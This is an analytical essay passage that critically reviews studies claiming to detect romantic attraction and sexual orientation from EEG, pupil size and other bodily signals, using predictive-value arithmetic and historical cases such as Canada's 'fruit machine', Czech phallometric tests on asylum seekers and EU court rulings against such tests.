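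Testing on new people avoids a common fault in EEG studies, but another kind of data leakage probably remains. Before the ten rounds began, the researchers compared the two classes on all 915 features and kept the 188 that differed significantly. They appear to have used everyone's recordings, including those of the students they later tested the classifier on. Even if no feature were linked to attraction, about 46 (5% of 915) would pass by chance. Those features would tend to separate the classes in the test data too, because the test data had helped to select them. Selecting features separately in each round, using only the training students, would show how much of the 85% depends on this leakage.

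The balanced test set matters even more for what the figure would mean in an app, where the classifier would meet photographs in their natural proportions. Before balancing, attraction made up 1,439 of 16,737 trials, or 8.6%. At that base rate:

PPV = (0.857 × 0.086) / (0.857 × 0.086 + 0.151 × 0.914) ≈ 35%

The classifier would flag about 1,233 of the 1,439 photographs that attracted the students and about 2,316 of the 15,298 that did not, so nearly two in three flags would be wrong. Overall accuracy would stay at about 85%, but a program that labelled every photograph "not attracted" would reach 91%.

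The PPV depends heavily on how common attraction is in a given setting. If attraction occurred in only 3% of views, the PPV would be about 15%. Attraction is much more common on speed dates. Participants in Hoffmann, Schiestl and colleagues (2024), *Sharing and Receiving Eye-Contact Predicts Mate Choice After a 5-Minute Conversation*, wanted to see 30% of their dates again. At that rate the PPV would be about 71%, if the classifier worked as well during a conversation as it did with photographs. Including the missing "a little" answers would probably make the classifier less accurate, since an app's users will sometimes be slightly interested and it would have to put those photographs in one class or the other.

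Even with a PPV of 35%, a flagged photograph would be four times as likely as an average one to show someone the student wanted to date, and about 98% of unflagged photographs would show someone the student did not want to date. Flagging might help a service decide which profiles to show first, but it is far too unreliable to establish what someone felt about a particular face.

*A portable affective computing system for identifying mate preference* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average accuracy of 88.4% using a method that searches for the most informative electrodes so that the equipment can be more portable. If sensitivity and specificity were both 88.4%, the PPV at the earlier base rate would rise only to about 42%.

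Zazon and Nissim (2025), in *Can your brain signals reveal your romantic emotions?*, added rejection to the simulated app. Hedrih (2025) describes the procedure in *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI*. Sixty-one students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel each looked at 200 photographs and marked who they found attractive. The researchers then told the students that other participants had seen their profile pictures, and showed them whether each person they had liked was supposedly attracted to them too. The researchers had invented this feedback, and told the students so after the experiment.

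The best model scored an average of 71.4% for attraction and 81.3% for rejection. These figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), although Hedrih calls them accuracy. An AUC of 71% means that, given one photograph the student liked and one the student did not, the model ranks the liked one higher 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. An AUC does not set the score above which someone counts as "attracted", so it cannot be turned into a PPV. The researchers also trained separate models for each participant, so an app that worked this way would have to ask every new user about many photographs before it could predict anything.

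The model's higher score for rejection may only reflect how the brain responds to seeing a yes or a no on the screen, whether or not the rejection hurt. An app already knows when it has displayed a rejection, so it does not need an EEG headset to detect that.

The models worked better for picky participants, who liked fewer of the faces. Zazon and Nissim suggest that picky people may have stronger brain signals about romantic preference. Another possible explanation is that attractive faces are rarer for picky people. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021) state in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals* that the brain produces a larger late response to uncommon items that a person is watching for. Someone watching for an occasional red square would show a similar response, so the response does not necessarily indicate attraction.

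### Faces chosen or generated from EEG

Davis and colleagues used this late response to predict preferences. They showed 31 volunteers 240 computer-generated faces at two per second, several times over, and asked them to mentally note the attractive ones. After each block, the volunteers clicked on the faces they had liked. The late response tended to be larger for faces that a volunteer picked more often. With the better of two methods, classifiers trained on each person's own recordings beat chance for 28 of the 31 volunteers.

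Davis and colleagues then applied collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and music recommendations. If two people have liked the same things, the program recommends to one what the other has liked. The researchers deleted some of the preferences they had estimated from EEG and used the program to predict them from the remaining ones, including other people's. The best version had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.53 for random guesses.

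The volunteers had seen all the faces, and the program predicted some of the responses, which the researchers had hidden from it. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Computers can now predict our preferences directly from our brain*, wrongly describes this as predicting attraction to faces that people had not yet seen. The comparison with random guesses also doesn't show how personal the predictions were. People agree to some extent about who is attractive, so a program could do fairly well by recommending the same popular faces to everyone.

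A related experiment did use new faces. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, researchers recorded EEG from 30 volunteers as they looked at artificial portraits, then fed the results to a program that generated new portraits meant to appeal to each person. In a double-blind test alongside matched control images, the new portraits fitted the volunteers' preferences with over 80% accuracy. This is better evidence that EEG can capture some personal taste in faces, at least when someone is cooperating and looking for attractive ones. It does not show that the volunteers would have wanted to date anyone who looked like that.

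### Pupils and phone cameras

Phones already have a camera facing the user, which makes them more practical than an EEG cap for taking measurements while someone browses dating profiles. In *Pupil size predicts partner choices in online dating*, Pronk, Bogaers and colleagues (2021) had 239 heterosexual participants accept or reject hypothetical partners while an eye tracker measured their pupils. Participants' pupils tended to be larger when they accepted a partner. This association was found across many choices, and a single reading may still be a poor guide to a single choice.

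Ehlers, Laverde Alfonso and Mazumder (2024), in *Towards Automated Decision Making in Dating Apps Through Pupillary Responses*, aimed to replace manual swiping with pupil responses. They argue that swiping by hand becomes tiring, and that people make mistakes when they use a phone one-handed or on the move. In a laboratory with constant lighting, 16 students each looked at 30 computer-generated faces and rated them on a four-point scale. They saw a scrambled version of each picture first, to control for brightness.

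The students' pupils widened by an average of 0.09 millimetres for the faces they liked least, 0.11 for both middle ratings and 0.13 for the faces they liked most. These differences were not statistically significant, and ordinary changes in light affect pupil size far more.

A classifier did better when it only had to separate the strongest likes from the strongest dislikes. It classified 77% of 26 test recordings correctly, while simple guessing strategies reached at most 57%. Only about 30% of the ratings were that strong. The 77% also comes from the best of 25 trained models, so luck probably contributed to the result.

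Ehlers and colleagues then had 12 men repeat the task at home, using an app on their own phones. Seven of the recordings were unusable. In the other five, pupils widened clearly for the most disliked faces and shrank below their resting size for the "rather do not like" group, which makes little sense if pupil size measures attraction. The researchers blame poor light, viewing distance and camera angle, and add that the software had more trouble with dark eyes. A dating app that relied on this software might fail more often for dark-eyed users.

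### Heart rate, skin conductance and gaze on real dates

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that romantic interest usually begins where people can interact, which photographs don't allow. Eliska Prochazkova of Leiden University and her colleagues studied attraction in person by setting up "dating cabins" at the Lowlands festival and other events. They randomly paired 140 young singles for blind dates and recorded their gaze with eye-tracking glasses, along with their heart rate and skin conductance. A barrier between the two people lifted for three seconds to give them a first look at each other, and later for two minutes of silent eye contact and two minutes of conversation, in an order that varied between couples (Samara, Roth and colleagues, 2022, *Can third-party observers detect attraction in others based on subtle nonverbal cues?*).

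According to Leiden University's *Heart rate and skin conductance predict romantic attraction* (2021), when people were attracted to their dates, the pair's heart rates and skin conductance tended to rise and fall together. Facial expressions, gestures and eye contact did not predict attraction, although women smiled and gestured a lot and men looked at women for longer. Prochazkova suggests that people unconsciously notice each other's tiny facial movements, but the Donders Institute's *Love at first sight?* describes the mechanism as still unclear.

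Human observers also struggle to detect attraction. Samara and colleagues showed people silent clips of the festival dates, three to nine seconds long, and asked them which daters wanted to meet again. The observers could not reliably tell. They beat chance for daters who were interested, but a tendency to answer yes would produce the same result. Heart and skin sensors might therefore pick up signs of attraction that onlookers miss, at least in so short a time.

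In *Bio-behavioral synchrony is a potential mechanism for mate selection in humans*, Zeevi, klein Selle and colleagues (2022) found a similar link among 32 students who wore wristbands on five-minute speed dates. Across the 42 dates with usable recordings, skin-conductance synchrony had a correlation of 0.51 with the couple's combined romantic interest, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers calculated this figure from the first two minutes of each date, which they chose after seeing that the effect was clearest there. The link remained significant over the full five minutes.

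The two teams seem to define synchrony slightly differently. In the Leiden account, it means that two people's signals rise and fall together. Zeevi and colleagues squared the correlation between the signals, so a couple whose readings moved in opposite directions could score as highly as one whose readings moved together.

Zeevi and colleagues predicted how dates had gone by combining synchrony with a video-based measure of how flexibly the couple took turns leading each other's movements. They classified 15 of 21 dates (71%) correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The paper gives a probability of 1.3%, but that matches the chance of getting 16 or more right. They also chose the dividing line between good and bad dates using the same 21 dates, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

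The test covered only the 21 dates on which both people were interested or neither was. It left out dates on which only one person was interested, where a false report of mutual attraction would do the most harm.

Neither experiment shows that synchrony causes attraction. People may synchronize because they already like each other, and some may do so with almost anyone. A device would also have to account for events that affect both people at once. If a glass smashes nearby, two people who dislike each other will probably both start to sweat a little more. Synchrony is also a relationship between two people's signals, so a wristband on one person cannot measure it without data from the other.

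Studies of eye contact have produced conflicting results. Hoffmann and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on both people during 240 speed dates, in which 60 participants each met four partners. Each extra minute of mutual eye contact nearly tripled the odds that the participant wanted another meeting, even after accounting for how attractive the two found each other. These results may differ from Leiden's because the couples talked freely for five minutes, while the festival dates included a fixed period of staring.

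Even in this study, the eye contact participants gave did not predict whether they wanted to meet again, though the eye contact they received did. An app that tracked how long its owner looked at a date would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the owner wanted to meet again. People are also poor judges of eye contact. Participants estimated that it had filled 60% of the conversation, but the glasses recorded about 8%.

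### What dating services might do with the signals

The proposed uses differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user. Yuan, He and Liu expect EEG to help match people in online and offline dating. Zazon and Nissim want to predict whether someone will swipe right or left, and use this to learn about the user's emotions. Ehlers and colleagues would have the phone make the choice, although they question whether people would want that.

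Yuan, Wang and colleagues also mention preventing romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to get money. Detecting attraction seems unlikely to achieve this. The victim's attraction is usually real, so their EEG would look normal. To expose the criminal, a service would have to persuade him to wear the cap, and a lack of attraction to one photograph would not prove that he was after money.

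None of these experiments tested a system in a working dating service. The BITS Pilani Neurotech Lab's *neurotech in action* describes a demonstration by a YouTube channel, The BCI Guys, in which an EEG headset swiped right whenever the wearer's surprise or arousal passed a threshold. That rule would also approve a profile that shocked the wearer. In 2021 the Copenhagen researchers guessed that devices would take at least ten years to become cheap and easy enough for casual users.

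Supporters have a good argument against the current way of matching people. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) gave two groups of students (163 and 187 people) long questionnaires about their personalities, values and ideal partners. A week or two later, each student went on about a dozen four-minute speed dates. The researchers used machine learning on more than a hundred traits and preferences per person to predict who would desire whom.

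The questionnaires predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people tended to desire others in general, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how desirable others found them. But they could not predict any of the attraction left after accounting for these two tendencies, which is one person's particular liking for another. Dating services that promise a personal match are offering to predict this particular liking, so it makes sense to look for a source of information other than questionnaires.

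Michiel Spapé, who co-wrote the Copenhagen study, points out that social norms may keep people from showing their real preferences online. His colleague Keith Davis hopes that brain recordings could help people understand themselves. Someone who has always looked for partners of one type might discover a strong response to faces they usually skip, and start to wonder why they skip them. Wanting this kind of self-knowledge seems reasonable if the user puts the headset on freely and nobody else sees the results.

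The speed-dating results support sensors less than they first appear to. Yuan, He and Liu cite them as evidence that self-reports are unreliable, but Joel and colleagues also measured attraction by self-report, asking the students straight after each date. The failure was in predicting attraction before the two people had met. Joel and colleagues suggest that attraction between two particular people may only become predictable once they have interacted. If so, an EEG response to a photograph comes too early, as does a questionnaire filled in before the date. Sensors worn on the date would record the interaction, but by then a service can ask both people whether they want to meet again.

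Tests of these classifiers also cannot show that EEG reveals hidden preferences. The classifiers learn from people's stated choices, and the tests count any disagreement between the EEG and what someone said as an error, even if the EEG was right and the person mistaken. To show that the EEG was right, researchers would need a later outcome, such as whether people were happier with partners picked using EEG than with those they picked themselves. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, recommendations based on EEG came close to those based on clicks, which are much easier to collect.

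Spapé also says that the brain signals appear very early and reflect immediate impressions more than considered behaviour. Knowing a person's first impression may be useful, but it is not necessarily truer than their later judgment. For example, a woman may be drawn to a man's face but have a good reason to swipe left after reading that he does not want children.

### Harms particular to dating

Many people keep an attraction to themselves, for example because the other person is a colleague or is married to a friend. A system that infers attraction could reveal it to anyone who can see the output. It could also reveal which gender some users are attracted to, although classifiers of sexual orientation have further problems.

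A jealous partner might use the technology as a loyalty test. Suppose a man insists that his girlfriend wear a headset while she looks at photographs of her 20 male colleagues, none of whom attracts her. At the specificity Yuan, He and Liu reported, the test would wrongly flag about three of them. If the errors are independent, it has about a 96% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If she refuses to take the test, he may treat her refusal as a confession.

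Even a correct flag would not justify the accusation. Pronk and colleagues found that the link between pupil size and accepting a potential partner did not depend on whether participants were in a relationship or on how good that relationship was. Pupil dilation in response to an attractive stranger is therefore poor evidence that someone is unhappy in their relationship, let alone planning to leave it.

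People who appear in the photographs face different risks, and they may not know that anyone is measuring responses to them. A service could rank its members by how strongly other people's bodies react to them. Dating apps can already rank people by swipes, but users choose how to swipe.

Research on synchrony suggests another kind of score. *Social and nonsocial synchrony are interrelated and romantically attractive* reports that people who tended to synchronise with their dates were also rated more romantically attractive. Among 32 people, the correlation was 0.415 for the first two minutes of each date. Over whole dates it fell to 0.342 and was no longer statistically significant. This is too little evidence to justify ranking anyone, and a person with a low score could do almost nothing to challenge or improve it.

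Automatic swiping would also mislead the people who receive the likes. If a phone sent a like for every photograph that Yuan, He and Liu's classifier flagged, about two in three likes would come from someone who did not want to date the recipient. Some recipients would reply and then find out that the sender was not interested.

A fraudster could also misuse the Helsinki method, which generates faces to suit one person's taste, to make a very effective fake profile. The fraudster would first need that person's EEG recordings, which are hard to obtain today but would be easier to get if dating services collected them.

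A dating app could profit from rejection by offering users a paid profile boost just after someone has turned them down, when they may be least able to judge whether it is worth the money. Apps can already do this without sensors, but bodily signals might help them estimate who takes rejection hardest. Zazon and Nissim's model has not been shown to measure this, though a company might act on such a score anyway. Davis and colleagues raise a similar concern about services that target people whose "neural profiles" suggest that they are prone to addiction or binge behaviour.

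Zazon and Nissim used false feedback to make students feel rejected, and told them the truth after the experiment. A company could misuse this method by inventing rejections to see which users then spend more, and never telling them the truth.

Companies would take on risks too. Ehlers and colleagues expect that users might abandon an app that seems to take away their choice of partner. A service that stored the signals would hold a record of its members' bodily responses to one another, which others might want to steal or use for new purposes.

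### Why a bodily response is not agreement

Better sensors could reduce many of these errors, but even a perfect measure of attraction would not show that a person had agreed to anything. Agreeing to a date is a decision that one person communicates to another, while a bodily response is involuntary and often comes before the decision. A woman can find a man attractive and turn him down because she is seeing someone else, or because she has heard how he treated his last girlfriend. She may also accept a date with another man because a friend speaks well of him, even though he has no effect on her pulse.

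One person's interest is also a poor predictor of the other's. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, participants wanted to see their partners again after 72 of the 240 dates. The partner felt the same in only 10 of those cases.

The difference between a physiological response and agreement matters far more with sex. People agree to a particular act with a particular person, and either of them can withdraw that agreement at any moment. Heart rate and skin conductance do not indicate any of this, and a wristband may display "excitement" when its wearer is frightened. Sexual arousal is no better as evidence of agreement, since someone can be aroused without desiring the person who is present.

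Findings about synchrony could lead people to mistake physiological signals for consent. Zeevi and colleagues found that synchrony in skin conductance had a correlation of 0.38 with women's sexual desire for their dates, but was not related to men's. That correlation leaves most of the differences in desire unexplained. More importantly, the women rated their attraction after a five-minute conversation, and a high rating did not commit them to anything. Someone accused of assault might still cite a physiological recording as evidence that the other person had consented.

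Agreeing in advance to let a device answer for the user could solve the problem for likes on a dating app, because a like only invites a conversation and the user can take it back. It cannot work for sex, because people must be free to change their minds, and they would lose that freedom if a device's reading could override a spoken "no" because of an earlier permission.

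## Testing people for sexual orientation

Since the early 1950s, governments have used bodily responses to overrule what people say about their sexuality. Czechoslovakia began by testing conscripts who said they were gay, to find out whether they were lying to avoid military service. A decade later, Canada used such tests to look for gay employees, who had strong reasons to hide their sexuality.

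### Canada's "fruit machine"

During the Cold War, the Canadian government treated homosexuality as a character defect, and as a security risk because Soviet agents might blackmail gay employees. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) investigated people in the civil service, the armed forces and its own ranks. In the early 1960s Frank Robert Wake, a psychology professor at Carleton University, developed a set of tests meant to identify gay men in government jobs and keep others from being hired. The tests became known as the "fruit machine", after a slang word for gay men.

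The person being tested sat in something like a dentist's chair, facing a black box that displayed pictures ranging from mundane scenes to sexually explicit photographs of men and women. A camera on a pulley photographed the person's pupils. The testers assumed that pupils widen with interest, so a man whose pupils widened at pictures of men was probably gay. Other instruments recorded changes in sweating and pulse in response to the pictures and to a list of "homosexual words". The testers told the first participants that the machine measured stress. Few people volunteered once they learned its real purpose.

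The machine didn't work. Each new slide changed the amount of light reaching the eye, which moved the pupil whatever the picture showed. The camera had to stand at an angle to avoid blocking the view, and the researchers did not allow for differences in pupil size or in the distance between people's eyes. The changes they were looking for were often smaller than a millimetre. Modern eye trackers would solve some of these problems, but the effect is tiny, only a few hundredths of a millimetre in the dating-app experiment with 16 students. Fear also widens the pupil, and a man who suspected that his job depended on the result might well have been frightened by a picture of a naked man, whatever his orientation.

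The tests ran from about 1960 to 1964, and the project lost its funding later in the decade. The RCMP continued the campaign without the machine and collected files on more than 9,000 people. Thousands of Canadians lost their jobs or resigned, and some died by suicide. The machine was a small part of the campaign that caused these losses. In 2017, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau apologised for the campaign, including the machine.

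### Genital tests for asylum seekers

The Czechoslovak test for conscripts was an early form of phallometry, which measures blood flow to the penis while a man looks at or listens to sexual material. Usually a mercury-filled ring records the circumference or an airtight cylinder records the volume, according to the UN refugee agency's *Comments on the Practice of Phallometry in the Czech Republic* (2011). Half a century later, Czech officials used the method on men seeking asylum from persecution for being gay.

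Czech officials could propose a phallometric test when a man's asylum interview contained inconsistencies, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The practice of 'phallometric testing' for gay asylum seekers*. A sexologist showed him heterosexual pornography, and if he had no physical reaction, the officials considered his homosexuality proven. Men who became aroused did not get asylum (BBC, *Czech gay asylum 'phallometric test' criticised by EU*).

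Both conclusions are unsound. A heterosexual man who is anxious, embarrassed or exhausted may show no reaction, and would then pass as gay on a false claim. A bisexual man may react and have a true claim rejected, even though his government might imprison him for his relationships with men.

The Czech government had to turn down false asylum claims, but hardly anyone can document their orientation. A nervous man might also prefer a physical test to losing his case over a muddled interview. The interior ministry said it had used phallometry in fewer than ten cases, always with written consent and only when no other method would do (CBS News, *Czechs Defend Arousal Testing of Gay Refugees*). It also said it had stopped in 2009 (MambaOnline, *Czechs Deny Penis Asylum Testing*). In September 2009, a German court halted the transfer of a gay Iranian man to the Czech Republic because he might face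 the test there.

UNHCR did not accept that the men had freely agreed to the test, because they did not know enough about it to give informed consent and refusing it could count against them. The agency also considered the test degrading, since it exposed the most private parts of the body to inspection for long periods and subjected people to pornography they might find shocking. Some of the men came from countries where they had never been able to speak openly about sex with men, let alone to an official. UNHCR thought a trained interviewer who knew the conditions in a man's country could assess his claim without the test, by asking about his feelings and experiences.

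### What EU authorities may ask

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the question in the case of three men, A, B and C, whose asylum claims Dutch authorities had rejected because they did not believe the men were gay. A had offered to take a test to prove he was gay, and C had submitted a film of himself having sex with a man, but neither persuaded the Dutch minister. C had based an earlier claim on a relationship with his employer's daughter, and the minister found B's account of his youth vague.

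Before the judges ruled, Eleanor Sharpston, an advocate general who advised the court, argued against phallometry in *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston* (2014). She reasoned that no recognised medical examination can establish a person's orientation, so a test for it cannot achieve its purpose and the intrusion into private life cannot be proportionate. A man can also produce a physical reaction by imagining something other than the picture in front of him. The Czech government had argued that more intrusive methods should remain available if milder ones failed and the applicant consented. Sharpston replied that consent would not make the evidence more convincing, and she doubted that someone in such a vulnerable position could consent freely.

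The court gave its judgment in December 2014 and summarised it in a press release, *The Court clarifies the methods by which national authorities may assess…*. An applicant's statement about his orientation is only the starting point, and officials may interview him and look for confirmation. But they may not judge him on stereotypes alone, ask for details of his sexual practices, or disbelieve him merely because he did not mention his orientation at first. They also may not accept sexual acts, films of them or "tests" of homosexuality as evidence, even if the applicant offers them.

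The court refused even voluntary evidence of this kind because it does not necessarily prove anything and by its nature violates human dignity. The judges also considered that if officials accepted films from some men, other applicants would feel they had to supply them.

Hungary was meanwhile using psychological tests. F, a Nigerian man, applied for asylum there in April 2015. The authorities found no contradictions in his statements but rejected his application in October because a psychologist could not confirm that he was gay. The psychologist had asked him to draw a person in the rain and had given him the Rorschach inkblot test and the Szondi test, which uses photographs of faces (Judging the Charter, a collection of summaries of EU rights cases). In these projective tests, an examiner infers a person's character from their responses to ambiguous material. A Hungarian forensic institute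 told the national court that the methods were appropriate.

In 2018 the EU court ruled that officials could not use a psychological report to check the sexual orientation of F, an asylum seeker. Its press release, *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test*, gives the reasons. F's future depended on the officials who commissioned the report, and they could have held it against him if he refused to be tested, so his consent was not necessarily free. The report intruded on the most intimate part of his life, and its reliability was limited at best. It was also unnecessary, since trained staff could judge whether his account was consistent and plausible. Officials may still commission expert reports if the methods are reliable enough and respect the applicant's rights, but they may not base a decision on those reports alone.

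These rulings depend only partly on how badly the tests worked. The dignity objection in *A, B and C* and the point about pressure in *F* would also apply to an accurate test, so a government could not easily avoid the rulings by replacing inkblots with a brain scan.

### Classifying orientation from resting EEG

Researchers in Zurich reported that a neural network could distinguish gay from heterosexual men by their EEG with 83% accuracy (Ziogas, Mokros and colleagues, *Deep Learning in the Identification of Electroencephalogram Sources Associated with Sexual Orientation*, 2023). Electrodes recorded the brain activity of 38 gay and 39 heterosexual men as they sat with their eyes closed for five minutes, without looking at erotic pictures or performing any task. The average age in both groups was just under 25. The researchers assigned men to a group using a questionnaire about their attractions,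 behaviour, fantasies and identity, and excluded two men whose answers fell in the middle.

The researchers first tested the old stereotype that gay men's brains resemble women's. If their resting brain activity did, a network trained to tell the sexes apart by that activity should often have labelled gay men as female. It labelled gay and heterosexual men as male about equally often, so the researchers trained a new network to predict sexual orientation.

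The researchers cut four minutes of each recording into 120 two-second pieces. They trained the network on 76 of the men, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every man had been the test case. This "leave-one-out" method is needed for a fixed label such as orientation, which is the same for all of a man's pieces. The network classified about 76% of the pieces correctly. When the researchers combined the results for each man's pieces by vote, it classified all 38 gay men correctly but only 26 of the 39 heterosexual men, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%.

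Guessing would almost never do this well on 77 people, but the score could be high for other reasons. Training stopped when the network's "validation loss", a measure of its errors on data outside the training set, failed to improve four times in a row. The paper describes no separate group of men for measuring this loss. If the researchers used the man they had left out for testing, this would have inflated the score, much as choosing the luckiest checkpoint did in the emotion studies. Their significance test would not have revealed this, because it appears to simulate random guesses. A stricter test would retrain the network on shuffled labels. The description of the sample also seems to swap the two groups' average questionnaire scores.

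It is unclear what the network had learned. The researchers used a method that maps which parts of a recording most influenced the network's answer. In individual recordings, these were mainly the alpha waves at the back of the head, a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that is strong in people resting with their eyes closed. In the group analysis, frequencies of about 17 and 48 cycles per second stood out. The 48-cycle result is hard to interpret as brain activity, because the researchers had filtered out frequencies above 25 cycles per second.

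Alpha waves also change with drowsiness, so a difference in how relaxed or sleepy the two groups were could have contributed to the result. The researchers found no group differences in handedness, sexual desire or performance on an attention test, which rules out some explanations but not a difference in relaxation or sleepiness. Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, warn that deep learning on EEG easily exploits illegitimate patterns in the training data. Ziogas and colleagues advise caution until someone confirms their result in an independent sample.

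The year before, a brain-imaging study of 45 heterosexual and 41 gay or lesbian people had reported an even higher figure (Clemens, Lefort-Besnard and colleagues, 2022, *Accurate machine learning prediction of sexual orientation based on brain morphology*). Using the volume of grey matter in 100 brain regions, a classifier was right 62% of the time, slightly better than chance. Using functional connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together at rest, it was right 92% of the time. The researchers tested the classifier on people outside the training set, and they too call their results preliminary.

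The two classifiers made opposite kinds of error. The Zurich network correctly classified every gay man but misclassified a third of the heterosexual men. The classifier based on connectivity correctly classified every heterosexual person but misclassified 17% of the gay and lesbian participants. These results don't contradict each other, because EEG and brain scans measure different things, but they give little reason to think that both classifiers found the same mark of orientation.

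### The critics' objections

The Zurich study drew angry reactions when it spread on Twitter in July 2023. Coda Story's *Researchers say their AI can detect sexuality* (2023) collected many of them, along with replies from Sebastian Olbrich, a psychiatrist at Zurich's University Hospital of Psychiatry who co-wrote the study.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design theorist, objected that the researchers had excluded bisexual men because they would have broken the model. Olbrich answered that research often has to limit complexity to establish a baseline, and that future studies should include more kinds of people. That is a reasonable defence of a first experiment, since the researchers would have learned very little from including the two excluded men. But a network with two possible answers will misclassify every bisexual man, and anyone who used it as a test could not tell which men those were.

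A related objection is that orientation isn't binary, even among people who don't call themselves bisexual. Qinlan Shen, a machine-learning researcher at Oracle Labs, pointed out that asexual people had also been left out. The Zurich paper itself describes orientation as a continuum. Its questionnaire scored men from 1 to 7, but the researchers reduced the scores to two labels. Choosing men near the two ends makes the groups easier to separate, just as Yuan, He and Liu made attraction easier to detect by leaving out the answer "a little".

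Abeba Birhane of Mozilla went further and wrote that brain correlates of homosexuality do not exist. That claim is too strong for the evidence, since two studies have reported such correlates and nobody has yet shown that either result is spurious. Birhane's other demand, that people should identify their own sexuality, is harder to answer. Participants in both studies reported their own orientation, so the test adds nothing when a man is willing to state his, and a man who is unwilling differs from everyone the network learned from.

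Even a genuine difference between groups can make a very poor test for individuals. Half of the men in Zurich were gay, so 38 of the 51 men whom the network labelled gay really were, or about 75%. Suppose instead that 5% of the men tested are gay. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

PPV = (1.00 × 0.05) / (1.00 × 0.05 + 0.333 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

Among 1,000 men, the network would correctly flag all 50 gay men and wrongly flag about 317 others. The connectivity classifier wrongly flagged none of the 45 heterosexual people, but that sample is too small to be sure that it never would. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, it would have about a one in ten chance of making no false alarms in a sample that size. With a 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than half of the people it flagged in the wider population would be gay.

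Campaigners worried most about political misuse. Mathias Wasik of All Out, an LGBT+ rights group, said that such systems become dangerous when governments or companies use them to sort people. The study appeared less than a month after Uganda's president signed a law that includes the death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality". Shen argued that states that punish LGBT+ people can and will use the technology for surveillance. This is a prediction, since there is no evidence that any state has used the Zurich network, but the Canadian and Czech cases show that governments have wanted such tests.

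### Olbrich's defence

In Smith's *AI gaydars are coming* (2023), Olbrich described the work as basic research with no direct benefit to gay people. He wanted to know whether orientation has any neurophysiological basis and how well deep learning works on EEG. Researchers are entitled to ask such questions, and nothing suggests that he meant harm. But others can use research for purposes the researcher did not intend. The fruit machine, for example, grew out of an American professor's study of how shoppers' pupils changed in grocery stores. The Zurich paper also reports its results as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, the measures used for diagnostic tests, which makes the method easier to mistake for one.

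Another part of the defence is that the participants were volunteers who identified as gay or heterosexual and gave written consent. Shen accepted that this made the study less troubling than earlier work at Stanford University, in which researchers trained a classifier on photographs from a dating site without the knowledge of the people shown. Consent justifies how the Zurich team collected its data, but it has no bearing on how someone else might use the network. The Czech authorities also had written consent for every test.

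Olbrich's best point is that there is no proof the method could work on people tested against their will. A man who clenches his jaw, keeps moving or refuses to close his eyes can ruin an EEG recording, and nobody can take one secretly from across a room. Clemens and colleagues' method needs a scanner, where head movement does similar damage. Still, a resting recording is less demanding than most tests. The person only has to sit still for five minutes, and a frightened prisoner may do that. It is unknown whether the network would then classify him correctly, although some of the same researchers published an ERP experiment in 2021 with men told to hide their orientation.

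Officials might use the EEG test on people without waiting for proof that it works. Wake's machine had never worked, and the Hungarian authorities relied on inkblot tests. An official who believed in the EEG test could also treat a spoiled recording as a sign that the man had something to hide.

Finally, Olbrich suggested that the findings could help to discredit conversion therapy, which is treatment meant to change someone's orientation. He argued that if orientation has a pattern in the brain, nobody can dismiss it as imaginary and reversible. This argument might persuade some people, and the study would do some good if it made even a few parents less likely to send a son for such treatment.

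The argument does not follow from the evidence, however. Everything people learn leaves traces in the brain, so finding a trace does not show that a trait is inborn or permanent. Olbrich himself said that the study looked for correlates of orientation, not its causes. Clemens and colleagues say that their data cannot show what caused the differences they found, and that living as a gay person may itself shape the brain. Biological research has also been used to support the other side. Ziogas and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scientists misused EEG to look for signs of disease in gay men. One of the studies they cite, from 1975, examined men who were seeking treatment. The case against conversion therapy is stronger without the EEG, because homosexuality is not an illness and needs no cure, whether or not a scanner can detect it.

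Olbrich thought misuse was unlikely but still called for regulation, and the EU has since banned certain systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data. He argued for preventing misuse while letting the research continue. Shen replied that researchers who hope to help gay people should involve them from the start and ask whether they want the technology at all.

### How an invalid test does harm

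A test that measures nothing can still do someone serious harm if officials believe it or find it useful. In F's case, the psychologist concluded only that the tests had failed to confirm that he was gay. The authorities used this to reject his asylum claim, even though they found his account consistent. The EU court ruled in his favour almost three years after he had applied, but it did not grant him asylum, because such rulings only interpret the law and leave the decision to the national court.

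The person tested also has very few ways to dispute the result. Someone accused by a neighbour can say that the neighbour is lying or was somewhere else that night. A Canadian clerk could not dispute the width of his own pupils in a comparable way, especially if he thought the machine was measuring stress. In the Czech cases, officials proposed the test because they already doubted the man's account. If he then explained that a reaction to pornography did not make him heterosexual, he was asking the same officials to trust his word over the test result.

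The consequences of an error depend on who uses the test. In an asylum office, the worst mistake is to label a gay man heterosexual, because he may be sent back to the people he fled. If the connectivity classifier's error rate held for asylum seekers, 17 out of every 100 gay applicants would get that result. If police were using the test to hunt gay men, the Zurich network's errors would be more dangerous, because a third of the heterosexual men they tested would also come under suspicion.

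Heterosexual men whom a test labels gay could still be harmed. Employers, police and neighbours act on what they believe about a person, and a printed result from a machine may be enough to convince them. European asylum law already takes account of this. According to Judging the Charter, the court repeated in F's case that an applicant does not have to be gay to need protection, as long as his persecutors think he is.

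## Sexual-offence assessment and criminal profiling

Forensic psychiatrists, who assess people for courts, prisons and secure hospitals, have a better reason than asylum officials to look beyond a man's own account of his sexuality. A man convicted of abusing a child may deny or play down an attraction to children because he has a lot to lose by admitting it. The attraction matters because it makes a further offence more likely. A psychiatrist who wrongly believes a denial could recommend releasing someone who goes on to abuse another child.

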